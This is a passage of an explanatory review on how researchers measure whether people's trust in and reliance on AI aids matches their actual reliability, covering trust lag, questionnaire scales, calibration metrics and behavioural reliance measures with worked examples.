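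The size of each change also depended on the participant's own answers. A failure reduced trust more if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and a correct recommendation raised trust more if the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. Yang and colleagues treat both effects as biases, but the second could be partly reasonable, since an aid is most useful when it is right about cases the person gets wrong. Either way, two people using equally reliable aids can trust them differently because one is better at the task, and that difference appears as noise in a correlation between trust and reliability.

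The asymmetry could explain why Rittenberg and colleagues' two improving aids had opposite effects on trust. Suppose every correct recommendation raises trust by one unit and every error lowers it by three. Trust then rises, on average, only if the aid is right more than 75% of the time. If an aid improves from 50% to 100% in even steps, the early losses and later gains cancel out, and with a slightly harsher penalty for errors, trust ends lower than it began. If an aid improves from 70% to 100%, the gains outweigh the losses. But the asymmetry is at most part of the explanation, because under this rule trust should rise fastest when the aid makes no errors, and the Dalhousie researchers report that trust was still falling at that point.

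A few bad errors can also have lasting effects on trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with the system's stated confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned whether they were right. For the control group, the system was generally more confident when it was correct throughout the experiment. For another group, the system gave five confident wrong answers after the first ten questions and then returned to normal for the remaining 45.

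The control group bet 7 cents on average, and the group that had seen five confident errors bet 5. The second group's bets stayed low, averaging 5.4 cents on the questions up to the fortieth and 5.3 cents after that, while the control group's average went from 6.6 to 6.8. Yet the second group became better at judging the answers, with their accuracy rising from 86% to 90%. Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bets as a stand-in for trust, but they measure it only loosely. Participants could also bet that the system was wrong, so a low bet may show doubt about their own judgement of the system as much as distrust of the system.

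When trust recovers slowly after a run of errors, the same level of reliability can go with lower trust than before the errors. A straight line can't represent this difference, but researchers can see it by plotting ratings in the order people gave them or by fitting separate slopes to periods of improvement and decline.

### Lag

People's trust may follow reliability accurately but with a delay. For example, a person's trust in each block of trials might equal the aid's reliability in the block before. If the aid improves steadily from 50% to 100% over six blocks, and the person's trust is right in the first block, the correlation between trust and reliability is 0.98. The lag appears mainly as an offset of about −8, which looks like mild under-trust. If the aid gets steadily worse, the same lag produces an offset of about +8, which looks like over-trust.

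The effect is much worse if the aid's reliability alternates between 90% and 50%. The person starts with a trust of 70, then trusts the aid at 90 when its reliability is 50% and at 50 when its reliability is 90%. The correlation over six blocks is about −0.9. The person is learning from every change, but a researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the person's trust was backwards.

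A simple check is to compare each trust rating with reliability in earlier blocks as well as the current one. Lee and Moray's time-series model similarly predicts trust on each trial from the previous trial's trust, the plant's output and whether a fault has occurred. A researcher can then separate how strongly a person reacts to a fault from how long the reaction lasts, which a single correlation cannot do.

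A user whose trust lags behind changes in an aid's reliability may be making the best possible use of the evidence. An aid that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of giving ten correct answers in a row, so a person who sees such a run has little reason to conclude that the aid has become perfect. Someone who changed their trust after every few answers would react faster to real changes, but would also react to many runs of luck.

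### Noticing a change and responding to it

A slope near zero can mean that a person noticed a change in reliability but kept their trust the same, or that they never noticed the change. In the Dalhousie experiments without feedback, changes were hard to notice. The colours were so evenly split that participants often couldn't see whether the aid was right, so their best clue was how often it agreed with them.

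Agreement with one's own answers is a weak clue to an aid's reliability. Suppose a person's own answers are right 65% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the aid's. The two agree on 50% of images when the aid is right half the time and on 65% when it is perfect, so a 50-point improvement in the aid raises agreement by only 15 points. For a person who is right 57% of the time, roughly the minimum for inclusion in Holland and colleagues' analysis, the rise is only seven points. It is unreasonable to expect such a person's trust to follow reliability with a slope of 1.

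The same arithmetic may also help to explain why, in Rittenberg and colleagues' study, reliability influenced trust more when participants were more confident in themselves. If confident participants were also more accurate, they could learn more about the aid from their disagreements with it. This is only a guess, because people's confidence often doesn't match their accuracy.

Feedback removed this difficulty in the study by Holland and Neyedli, yet trust still did not follow reliability. Anyone counting would have seen the improving aid make about 25 errors in the first 50 images and none in the last 50. Tan and colleagues' estimates suggest that people who are looking for a decline in reliability can notice a much smaller change within a similar number of trials. Participants therefore had enough information to adjust their trust, but their ratings may have stayed flat because they weren't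 paying attention to the aid's errors. They had their own task to do, and nobody had asked them to keep track of the aid.

Participants' performance did rise and fall with the aid's reliability, more strongly in the group whose aid got worse. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign that people were complacent and kept relying on the aid without checking it. The pattern does not show that participants noticed the changes, because anyone who follows an aid's advice at a constant rate will do better when the advice is better.

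Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by asking people to estimate the aid's reliability as well as rate their trust, as Merritt and colleagues did. If reliability affects trust only through people's beliefs about it, and the relationships are linear, the slope of trust against actual reliability equals the slope of estimated reliability against actual reliability multiplied by the slope of trust against estimated reliability. A slope of 0.3 could come from a person whose estimates rise by only three points for every ten-point improvement and whose trust matches those estimates, or from a person who estimates reliability perfectly but whose trust rises by only three points for every ten. Better feedback might help the first person, but the second would learn nothing new from it. Neither of the later Dalhousie studies asked participants for such estimates, so either explanation could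 account for their flat trust ratings.

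## Questionnaires and accuracy estimates set against actual accuracy

A person's estimate of an aid's reliability can be compared directly with its actual reliability. If someone thinks an aid is right 90% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, the estimate is ten percentage points too high. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 cannot be compared this way, because trust and reliability are on different scales.

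### Seven points and 100 per cent

Converting the rating to a percentage doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the method. One researcher might divide 5 by 7 and get 71%, which looks like under-trust of 9 points. Another might subtract 1 from both numbers first, because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0, and get 67%, which looks like under-trust of 13 points. Both methods assume that the top answer is the right one for a perfect system and that the steps between answers are equal, but the person who circled 5 may have assumed neither.

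Trust ratings are certainly at the ordinal level of measurement, where a higher number means more trust but the steps may differ in size. Researchers who average the ratings treat them as interval, with equal steps. Suppose two people in one group both answer 4, and two people in another group answer 2 and 7. The second group has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. But if the steps near the top of the scale are small, so that an answer of 7 represents a trust of only 5.5, the second group's average falls to 3.75, below the first group's. Comparisons between groups and measures of trust sensitivity can both go wrong in this way.

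Even if trust and reliability were both measured in equal steps, that would not be enough to subtract one from the other. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both interval scales, but subtracting 50°F from 30°C is meaningless until one is converted into the other. Conversion is possible because water freezes at a known point on each scale. Trust and reliability have no agreed fixed points of this kind.

### What trust questionnaires measure

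The most popular questionnaire is Jian, Bisantz and Drury's, published in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires, note that its developers tested words but used statements in the final version, without reporting how they got from the words to the statements. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements during development, and they found no test of validity, that is, of whether the questionnaire measures what it is supposed to.

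The questionnaire may also make systems look more trusted than they are. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the original version is skewed toward positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. If the bias raises everyone's score by the same amount, it does not affect comparisons between groups, but it makes calibrated people appear to over-trust when researchers subtract reliability from the score.

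Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they borrow, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". People judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, so a rating of 5 in one study may not mean the same as a 5 in another. Other researchers ask a single question about trust. This is often the only practical choice when an experiment needs a rating every few minutes, but the researchers then can't check whether answers to different questions about trust would have agreed.

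It is also unclear how many things the 12 statements measure. Seven are about trust and five are about distrust ("The system is deceptive"). The developers found that trust and distrust were almost perfectly opposed, with correlations of about −0.95, and concluded that they were opposite ends of one dimension. Many later researchers have therefore reversed the distrust answers and averaged all 12.

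Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust are separate dimensions. Each of 1,485 people watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car, with one system performing well and the other badly. The trustworthy chatbot answered basic questions correctly, while the untrustworthy one made errors such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A statistical model with a single dimension fitted the ratings poorly. A model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted better, though one of the three main measures of fit was still outside the recommended range. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70.

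Even that figure probably overstates how opposed trust and distrust are. It combines people who watched good and bad systems, and a bad system both lowers trust and raises distrust. The averages and spreads that Scharowski and colleagues give for each video imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video, so two people with the same trust score can evidently differ a good deal in distrust.

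This doesn't settle whether distrust is a separate attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements, which can create a second dimension from wording alone. They argue against this explanation on the grounds that trust and distrust were related to emotions to different degrees. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. But the emotion questionnaire also had positive and negative items, so a habit of agreeing with positive wording could produce part of this pattern. The advice to report two scores seems sound either way, because readers cannot tell from a combined score which one changed.

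The choice also affects the gap found by subtracting a trust score from actual accuracy. People who watched the trustworthy chatbot gave it an average of 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust. Subtracting 1 from the trust score and dividing by 6 gives 60%. Reversing the distrust answers and averaging all 12 answers gives 5.04, or 67%. The chatbot had answered everything correctly, so a researcher could report under-trust of 40 or 33 percentage points from the same answers. People may not have under-trusted the chatbot at all, since a few easy questions are little reason to trust it completely.

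### A chatbot that did the subtraction

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness during use, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifteen participants used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The software recorded over-trust when the trust score was higher than the trustworthiness score by more than a set threshold (0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task), and under-trust when it was lower by more than that threshold.

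All 15 sessions began in under-trust, before any participant had used the chatbot. The starting trust score averaged 0.658 and came from a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7, converted by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6. The starting trustworthiness score was 0.925 for everyone, taken from the underlying language model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The participants were not especially suspicious, as their average answer on intention to trust was 5.02 out of 7.

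To count as well calibrated at the start, a participant needed an average answer of at least 6.1 in the hiring task or 6.2 in the legal one. It was almost impossible to be classed as over-trusting, and in the hiring task even someone who answered 7 to every question would have counted as well calibrated. Ding and colleagues accept that the software itself had imposed the state it reported, and call this a measurement mismatch.

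A second fault in the questionnaire was that Ding and colleagues did not reverse the scores for the questions about privacy concerns and risk aversion, so participants who worried more received higher trust scores.

The scores had other problems during sessions. A hidden observer marked events as good or bad for trustworthiness. The trust score depended mainly on whether the participant accepted the chatbot's answers, which is reliance rather than trust. The software also lowered the trustworthiness score for a faulty answer before the participant had seen it. In one session, this produced the largest gap of all between the two scores, an apparent over-trust of 0.38 that shrank as soon as the participant read and rated the answer.

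The share of people who seem miscalibrated also depends on the threshold, and nothing outside the software establishes which threshold is right. With the thresholds that Ding and colleagues chose, 103 of 144 recorded steps (72%) counted as over-trust or under-trust. About half would have counted with a threshold of 0.15, and only 9% with 0.30.

Such errors matter if a system acts on them. When the software classified a participant as under-trusting, it displayed a message that the system "performs well in general" and that the user could rely on it. A participant with reasonable doubts would have received the same encouragement as one with unreasonable doubts. Ding and colleagues recommend starting from evidence about the task, or leaving the calibration state undefined until there is enough evidence. Starting from task evidence would give a better estimate of trustworthiness, but it would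 not put the questionnaire on the same scale.

### Asking how likely the system is to be right

The main remedy is to ask for a probability instead of a rating. A researcher can ask about the system as a whole ("How many of its next 100 answers will be right?") or about one output at a time ("How likely is this answer to be right?"). Either way, the person's estimate and the system's accuracy are both percentages.

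The calibration gap is average confidence minus actual accuracy. If a person is 80% confident in each of ten answers from a system and six are right, the gap is +20 percentage points. With only ten answers, that gap could be due to chance, because a system that is right 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right.

The gap can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose the person is 60% confident in ten further answers, of which eight are right. Average confidence over all 20 answers is now 70%, accuracy is 70% and the gap is zero, although the person was 20 points out both times. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, ignoring the direction of the error in each bin, and averaging:

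ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. In the example, ECE is 20 points.

ECE needs a lot of data. If a bin has only four answers, and the person is 75% confident in each and perfectly calibrated, chance alone produces an average error of 16 percentage points in that bin. Researchers often pool many people's answers to get around this, but then one person's over-confidence can cancel out another's under-confidence.

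A person can have a low ECE without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gives 75% for every output of a system that is right 75% of the time has an ECE of zero but no idea which outputs are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models that state their own confidence.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

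The table shows four imaginary users of a system that is right in 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. Half the cases are easy and half are hard, so the system is right 75% of the time overall. The last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the user's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

| User | Confidence in easy cases | Confidence in hard cases | Calibration gap | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
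|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| F | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| G | 100% | 80% | +15 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.190 |
| H | 60% | 90% | 0 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.255 |

E, F and H score equally well on the calibration gap, although H has the cases backwards. ECE distinguishes H from the other two but does not distinguish E from F. AUC distinguishes E from F but is the same for F and G, although G is over-confident about everything.

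The Brier score responds to both faults. It equals the squared calibration error, plus the variance of the outcomes (0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 here), minus resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between the person's confidence levels. For F, calibration error is zero and resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225. G has the same resolution but adds 0.025 of squared calibration error, and so scores slightly worse than E, whose estimates don't separate easy cases from hard ones. The total score alone doesn't show that G could improve by lowering every estimate, while E has to learn which cases are hard.

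The difference between calibration and resolution turns up in real data as well. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals of a language model's confidence, based on the model's statements, its behaviour and its internal activity. Their ECEs were between 3.6 and 4.3 points, too close to tell apart, but the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of the stated one. (The signals covered partly different questions.)

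### How well people judge language models' answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues applied both measures to people. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and usually its explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are old, so the results are better evidence about how people read explanations than about how accurate current models are.

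In the first experiment, participants saw each model's ordinary explanations and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with average AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, distinguished them much better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants were also too confident about the multiple-choice answers. Their ECE for GPT-3.5 was about 29 points, and it was no lower among those who thought they knew the subject well.

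Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" differently, to mean the difference between how well people's confidence matches the model's accuracy and how well the model's own confidence matches it. A badly calibrated model could have a small gap in this sense even if its users were far too confident.

The over-confidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence, so they included more questions that were difficult for the models than a random sample would have. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its questions correctly. If a participant expected 75% because that was about right for the questions people usually ask, they would have looked 20 points over-confident. The selection is less likely to explain the poor discrimination, since a wide range of difficulty should, if anything, make right and wrong answers easier to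 tell apart.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and more confident when it was longer. The extra length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of the model's confidence.

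Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with low confidence. Both calibration and discrimination were better in this subset than in the first experiment. This was a simulation using existing answers, and nobody used a chatbot that worked this way, but the improvement is plausible because participants clearly paid attention to the wording.

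Wording that matched the model's confidence improved participants' estimates of its accuracy, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on a doubtful answer. Across these experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases.

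Discrimination would be more useful to someone who could check an answer or leave the question open, but the AUC would have to be much higher than 0.6. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a language model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers. With an AUC of 0.71, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. A person with an AUC of 0.6 would usually have to discard more.

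### Whether an accuracy estimate measures trust

Replacing a trust rating with an accuracy estimate solves the scale problem only if the estimate still measures trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. In the study, 418 people in the UK saw the output of an AI system that judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. For each of 15 lesions, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. Trust correlated with estimated accuracy at 0.87 and with trustworthiness at 0.93. The averages were also close, at 70 for trust and 72 for estimated accuracy.

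One reading is that trust in a single prediction is little more than a belief about whether it is right. Ventura and colleagues suggest instead that participants may not have been able to distinguish the concepts without more guidance. The design also gave participants little reason to try, since they answered three similar questions about each lesion on identical sliders and only the accuracy estimates could earn them a bonus. Trust, in Lee and See's definition, involves vulnerability, but participants had little to lose because the lesions belonged to strangers and only a £1.50 bonus was at stake.

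People's trust in a system and their estimates of its accuracy would probably diverge if more depended on the answer. Two people might agree that an app is right about 95% of moles, but only one is willing to skip the doctor on its advice, because the other thinks a 5% chance of missing a cancer is too high. Their estimates are equally accurate, but they do not trust the app equally. People can also trust a system that they think is often wrong, as when somebody happily follows a film recommendation that they think has a 60% chance of being good.

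Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs come before the attitude of trust. An accuracy estimate measures one of those beliefs, and Merritt and colleagues were right to record it separately from trust. The estimate can show that someone overestimates a system's accuracy, which will often be why they over-trust it, but it cannot detect over-trust from other sources, such as a friendly voice that makes a person comfortable with a system they know to be unreliable. Researchers who use estimates would do better to call the result "calibration of perceived accuracy" and to ask about trust as well.

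### What a reliability figure leaves out

Even a perfect measure of trust must be compared with something, usually the system's reliability, which treats all errors alike. Suppose a system examines 100 skin lesions, of which 20 are cancerous. It flags 25 as cancer and is right about 15 of them, so it raises 10 false alarms and misses 5 cancers.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
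| Accuracy | Share of all judgements that are right | 85% |
| Precision | Share of flagged lesions that are cancerous | 60% |
| Recall | Share of cancers that the system flags | 75% |

A person whose trust in this system is 75% trusts it too little by the first benchmark, too much by the second and exactly enough by the third. Precision matters most to someone deciding whether to worry about a flagged mole. If the mole is unflagged, the relevant figure is how often such moles turn out to be harmless, which is 93% here (70 of 75).

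Ventura and colleagues compared their participants' answers with several such benchmarks, and the results depended on the benchmark. In all five groups, trust in individual predictions did not differ significantly from the accuracy participants had experienced. Scores on a general trust questionnaire matched that accuracy in only one group, but matched recall in four. Ventura and colleagues doubt that these matches are more than coincidence, and using so many benchmarks made some matches likely.

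The choice of cases can also make people look more responsive than they are. Ventura and colleagues divided the lesions into five sets, and the system performed better on some sets than on others. Which set a participant saw accounted for about 6% of the variance in trust but 31% of the variance in the distance between trust and the benchmarks. They take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But if every participant had rated every prediction at 70, the distance would still have varied from set to set, because the benchmarks did. We would expect the much larger figure for distance if trust mostly stayed the same while performance changed.

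An average over easy and hard cases has a similar weakness. In the table of imaginary users, E's estimate of 75% is right for the mixture of cases. If E's employer sent the easy cases elsewhere, E would be over-confident by 15 points with the same estimate. The same problem occurs when a researcher measures reliability on one set of tasks and trust on another. Ding and colleagues took their chatbot's starting score from academic test questions, but their participants wanted help with contracts, candidates and accounts. They also said they could tolerate an incomplete answer to an open-ended question but not a wrong calculation or legal term, and a single score can't represent both standards.

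Comparing overall trust with overall accuracy is a bigger problem for general-purpose systems, because they do many different things. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes excellent poems but unreliable lists of scientific references. A user who trusts it with poems and checks every reference is well calibrated, but a study that compared the user's overall trust with the chatbot's overall accuracy might find the user poorly calibrated. Asking about each task separately would fix this.

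Comparing people's accuracy estimates with a system's actual accuracy does not show whether they are right to trust its purpose, the third of Lee and See's grounds for trust. A shop's chatbot might describe products correctly 98% of the time and still recommend whichever ones earn the shop the most money. A customer who estimated its accuracy at 98% would be perfectly calibrated but could still be wrong to take its advice.

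## Behaviour scored as over-reliance or under-reliance

Unlike trust ratings and accuracy estimates, which rely on self-report, the behavioural measure is based on what people do. It also avoids mismatched scales, because actual use and ideal use are measured in the same unit. If the ideal number of images to hand to an aid is 15 and a person hands over 18, they have over-relied on it by three images.

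### Delegating images to an aid

In a 2020 study, Jensen and colleagues measured over-trust and under-trust this way using an online game. Participants worked with an automated detector to find dangerous vehicles in sets of images. Before each of five rounds, they chose how many images to give the detector and how many to check themselves, knowing they would earn credit for both speed and accuracy. The detector had either high or low reliability and communicated in either a humanlike or a machinelike way. Each participant used only one of the four versions.

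The ideal for each level of reliability was the number of delegated images that gave the best performance. Wischnewski and colleagues explain that delegating 18 images could then count as over-trust and delegating only 10 as under-trust.

A made-up version of the game shows where such an ideal comes from. Suppose each round has 20 images, and a person who checks k of them gets each one right with a probability of 1 − 0.02k, because every extra image leaves less time for the others. If the detector is right with probability R, the expected number of right answers is:

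k(1 − 0.02k) + (20 − k)R

The average number of right answers is highest when the person checks k = 25(1 − R) images, where R is the detector's reliability. With an 80% reliable detector, the person should check five images and delegate 15, for an average of 16.5 right answers. With a 60% reliable detector, they should check ten and delegate ten, for an average of 14.

Someone who delegated 12 images regardless of reliability would give the weaker detector two too many and the better one three too few. Jensen and colleagues found the same pattern, over-trust in the low-reliability detector and under-trust in the high-reliability one, so their participants may have adjusted too little to reliability or not at all. Such errors may also do little harm. In the made-up game, delegating 12 images instead of 15 lowers the score by less than a fifth of a right answer per round, so the number of misallocated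 images is a poor measure of harm.

Wischnewski and colleagues report that participants thought the humanlike detector more benevolent, but that this did not change their behaviour. An earlier experiment by the same team had a similar result. *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019) describes a closely related game with 147 participants, in which the detector admitted its errors after each round and blamed itself, its developers or a third party's algorithm. The detector's reliability affected both people's use of it and their stated trust in it, while the choice of whom to blame affected only their stated trust. In both games, a change in the detector's manner improved people's opinion of it but did not lead them to use it more.

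### Inferring over-trust from a choice

In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tried to detect over-trust while people worked, without interrupting them with questions. Their 70 participants used a simulated drone to look for potholes at 24 checkpoints along a road. At each checkpoint, they chose "Auto" to let the drone inspect the road or "Manual" to inspect the image themselves.

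The method compares three probabilities. P_auto is the chance that the drone gets an inspection right, P_man is the chance that the person does, and P_trust is the person's own estimate of P_auto. Over-trust would ordinarily mean that P_trust is higher than P_auto, but P_trust is hard to observe. Okamura and Yamada therefore use narrower definitions:

- Over-trust: P_trust > P_man and P_man > P_auto
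- Under-trust: P_trust < P_man and P_man < P_auto

They infer the first half of each definition from the person's choice. Someone who presses "Auto" presumably thinks the drone is better at the task than they are, and someone who presses "Manual" presumably thinks the opposite. The second half comes from separate estimates of how well the drone and people perform. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a thunderstorm. In a preliminary test, people inspecting the road manually were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in the storm. Choosing "Manual" in good weather therefore counted as a sign of under-trust, and choosing "Auto" in the storm counted as a sign of over-trust.

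Half of the groups saw the warning "This choice might not be a good idea" when a participant made a questionable choice and had made another of the same kind at either of the previous two checkpoints. The software required two such choices because a single one could be a slip.

The table shows how often each group chose "Manual". Ideal use would be 0% in good weather and 100% in the storm.

| Order of weather | Warnings | First eight checkpoints | Middle eight | Last eight |
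|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

In the first row, people who had started in good weather hardly changed their behaviour when the storm arrived, even though an indicator on the screen always displayed the drone's current reliability. The warnings seem to have helped, but the warned group still relied on the drone for half of its inspections in the storm, when the drone was no better than chance. The warnings made less difference among people who had started in the storm. Each group had only 14 to 21 people, so the differences between rows are rough estimates.

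Inferring trust from a choice works only if people know how accurate they are. Suppose a participant correctly believes that the drone is right half the time in a storm but thinks their own inspections are right only 40% of the time. They press "Auto", and the method records over-trust, although they judged the drone correctly and only underestimated their own accuracy. Okamura and Yamada reduced this risk by telling participants that people were right about 75% of the time on average.

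An average can also be the wrong standard for an individual. The drone's advantage in good weather was only five points, and Okamura and Yamada's reported effect size implies that people's success rates in the preliminary test had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Some of that spread must be luck, but some participants who chose "Manual" in good weather were probably right to, because they were better than the drone.

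The method also misses errors that don't affect the choice. A person who thinks the drone is right 99% of the time in good weather overestimates its accuracy by 11 points, but pressing "Auto" is still the better option, so the method records no error. If the weather then worsens, the same belief could become dangerous. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) makes the related objection that the method can detect over-trust only after a series of choices, too late to prevent the first mistakes.

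### Answering before and after advice

Someone who delegates a task does not show what they would have done themselves. Many studies of AI advice therefore use a sequential protocol, in which participants answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, as in Holland and colleagues' colour task. In a concurrent protocol, participants see the question and the advice together and answer once.

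Four simple measures are common:

- The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the final answer matches the AI's.
- The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.
- The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person ends up giving too.
- The under-reliance rate is the share of the AI's right answers that the person ends up rejecting.

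Researchers don't always use the same denominators. For example, some count over-reliance only in cases where the person's first answer was right, which can change the result a great deal.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a more careful pair of measures in 2023. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person did |
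|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Took right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept a wrong answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Took wrong advice |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer that the AI shared |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Dropped a right answer that the AI shared |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Ended up wrong, as the AI was |
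| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Found the right answer despite the AI |

Only the first four rows enter the measures, because in those rows either the person or the AI was right at the start, but not both:

- Relative AI reliance = took right advice / (took right advice + kept a wrong answer)
- Relative self-reliance = kept a right answer / (kept a right answer + took wrong advice)

Relative AI reliance measures how often people accept help when they need it, and relative self-reliance measures how often they resist advice that would mislead them. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

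### A hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose a person working alone is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the AI is right in 90. Both are right in 63 cases, only the AI in 27, only the person in 7 and neither in 3. They disagree in the 34 cases where only one of them is right, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same.

The table compares a person who always follows the AI, a person who never does, and a person who follows it selectively. The selective person takes the AI's advice in 20 of the 27 cases where only the AI is right and in 2 of the 7 cases where only the person is right.

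| Measure | Always follows | Never follows | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 66% | 88% |
| Switch rate | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Over-reliance rate | 100% | 30% | 50% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 30% | 8% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 0% | 74% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 100% | 71% |

The person who never follows the AI still agrees with it 66% of the time and has an over-reliance rate of 30%. They made three of the same mistakes as the AI by coincidence, and the over-reliance rate counts these as if they came from following the AI. Relative self-reliance avoids this problem because it leaves out cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start.

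Neither of the relative measures means much without the other. Always following the advice or never following it gives a total of 100% across the two measures, and so does tossing a coin in every disagreement, which scores about 50% on each. The selective person's total is 145%. The extra 45 percentage points are the difference between how often the person accepts right advice (74%) and wrong advice (29%), which is a simple measure of discrimination.

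The selective person can often tell good advice from bad but is right less often than the person who accepts everything, so better discrimination does not always lead to better results. If nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with, final accuracy in this example is 63 + 27 × relative AI reliance + 7 × relative self-reliance. Getting better at accepting right advice therefore raises accuracy almost four times as much as an equal improvement in resisting wrong advice, because the AI is right in most disagreements. Raees and Papangelis say that people who accept everything from an accurate system are merely complying with it and that their reliance is not appropriate, but whether these people are making a mistake depends on how one defines ideal use.

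### Which measures recent studies use

In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Of 729 search results from 2018 onwards, they kept 22 papers, most published between 2023 and 2025. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, reasoning that these measures show whether people used the AI but not whether they were right to use it.

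The metrics in the remaining papers include over-reliance and under-reliance, relative reliance on the AI and on oneself, and complementary performance, which measures whether the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. Raees and Papangelis sort the papers by three views of appropriate reliance, with ten papers in each of the two largest groups, and conclude that the field has no agreed standard. Twenty of the 22 papers also included subjective measures.

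Twenty studies recruited novices, and only two recruited experts in the task or people experienced with AI. Using novices matters more for behavioural measures than for most others, because relative self-reliance depends on people having correct answers of their own to stick to. Fifteen studies used a real AI system and seven a simulated one. Seven studies reported that their interventions improved reliance, five reported that they worsened it, and six found no clear effect.

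### Confident and unconfident advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) used the sequential protocol to test how an AI's stated confidence affects reliance. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After each answer, they saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles, while participants in a pilot study had solved only about 26% on their own.

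The confidence label was calibrated for eight puzzles, meaning that right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. It was miscalibrated for seven, and the AI expressed medium confidence for the other five. Accuracy rose from the first answer to the final one by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

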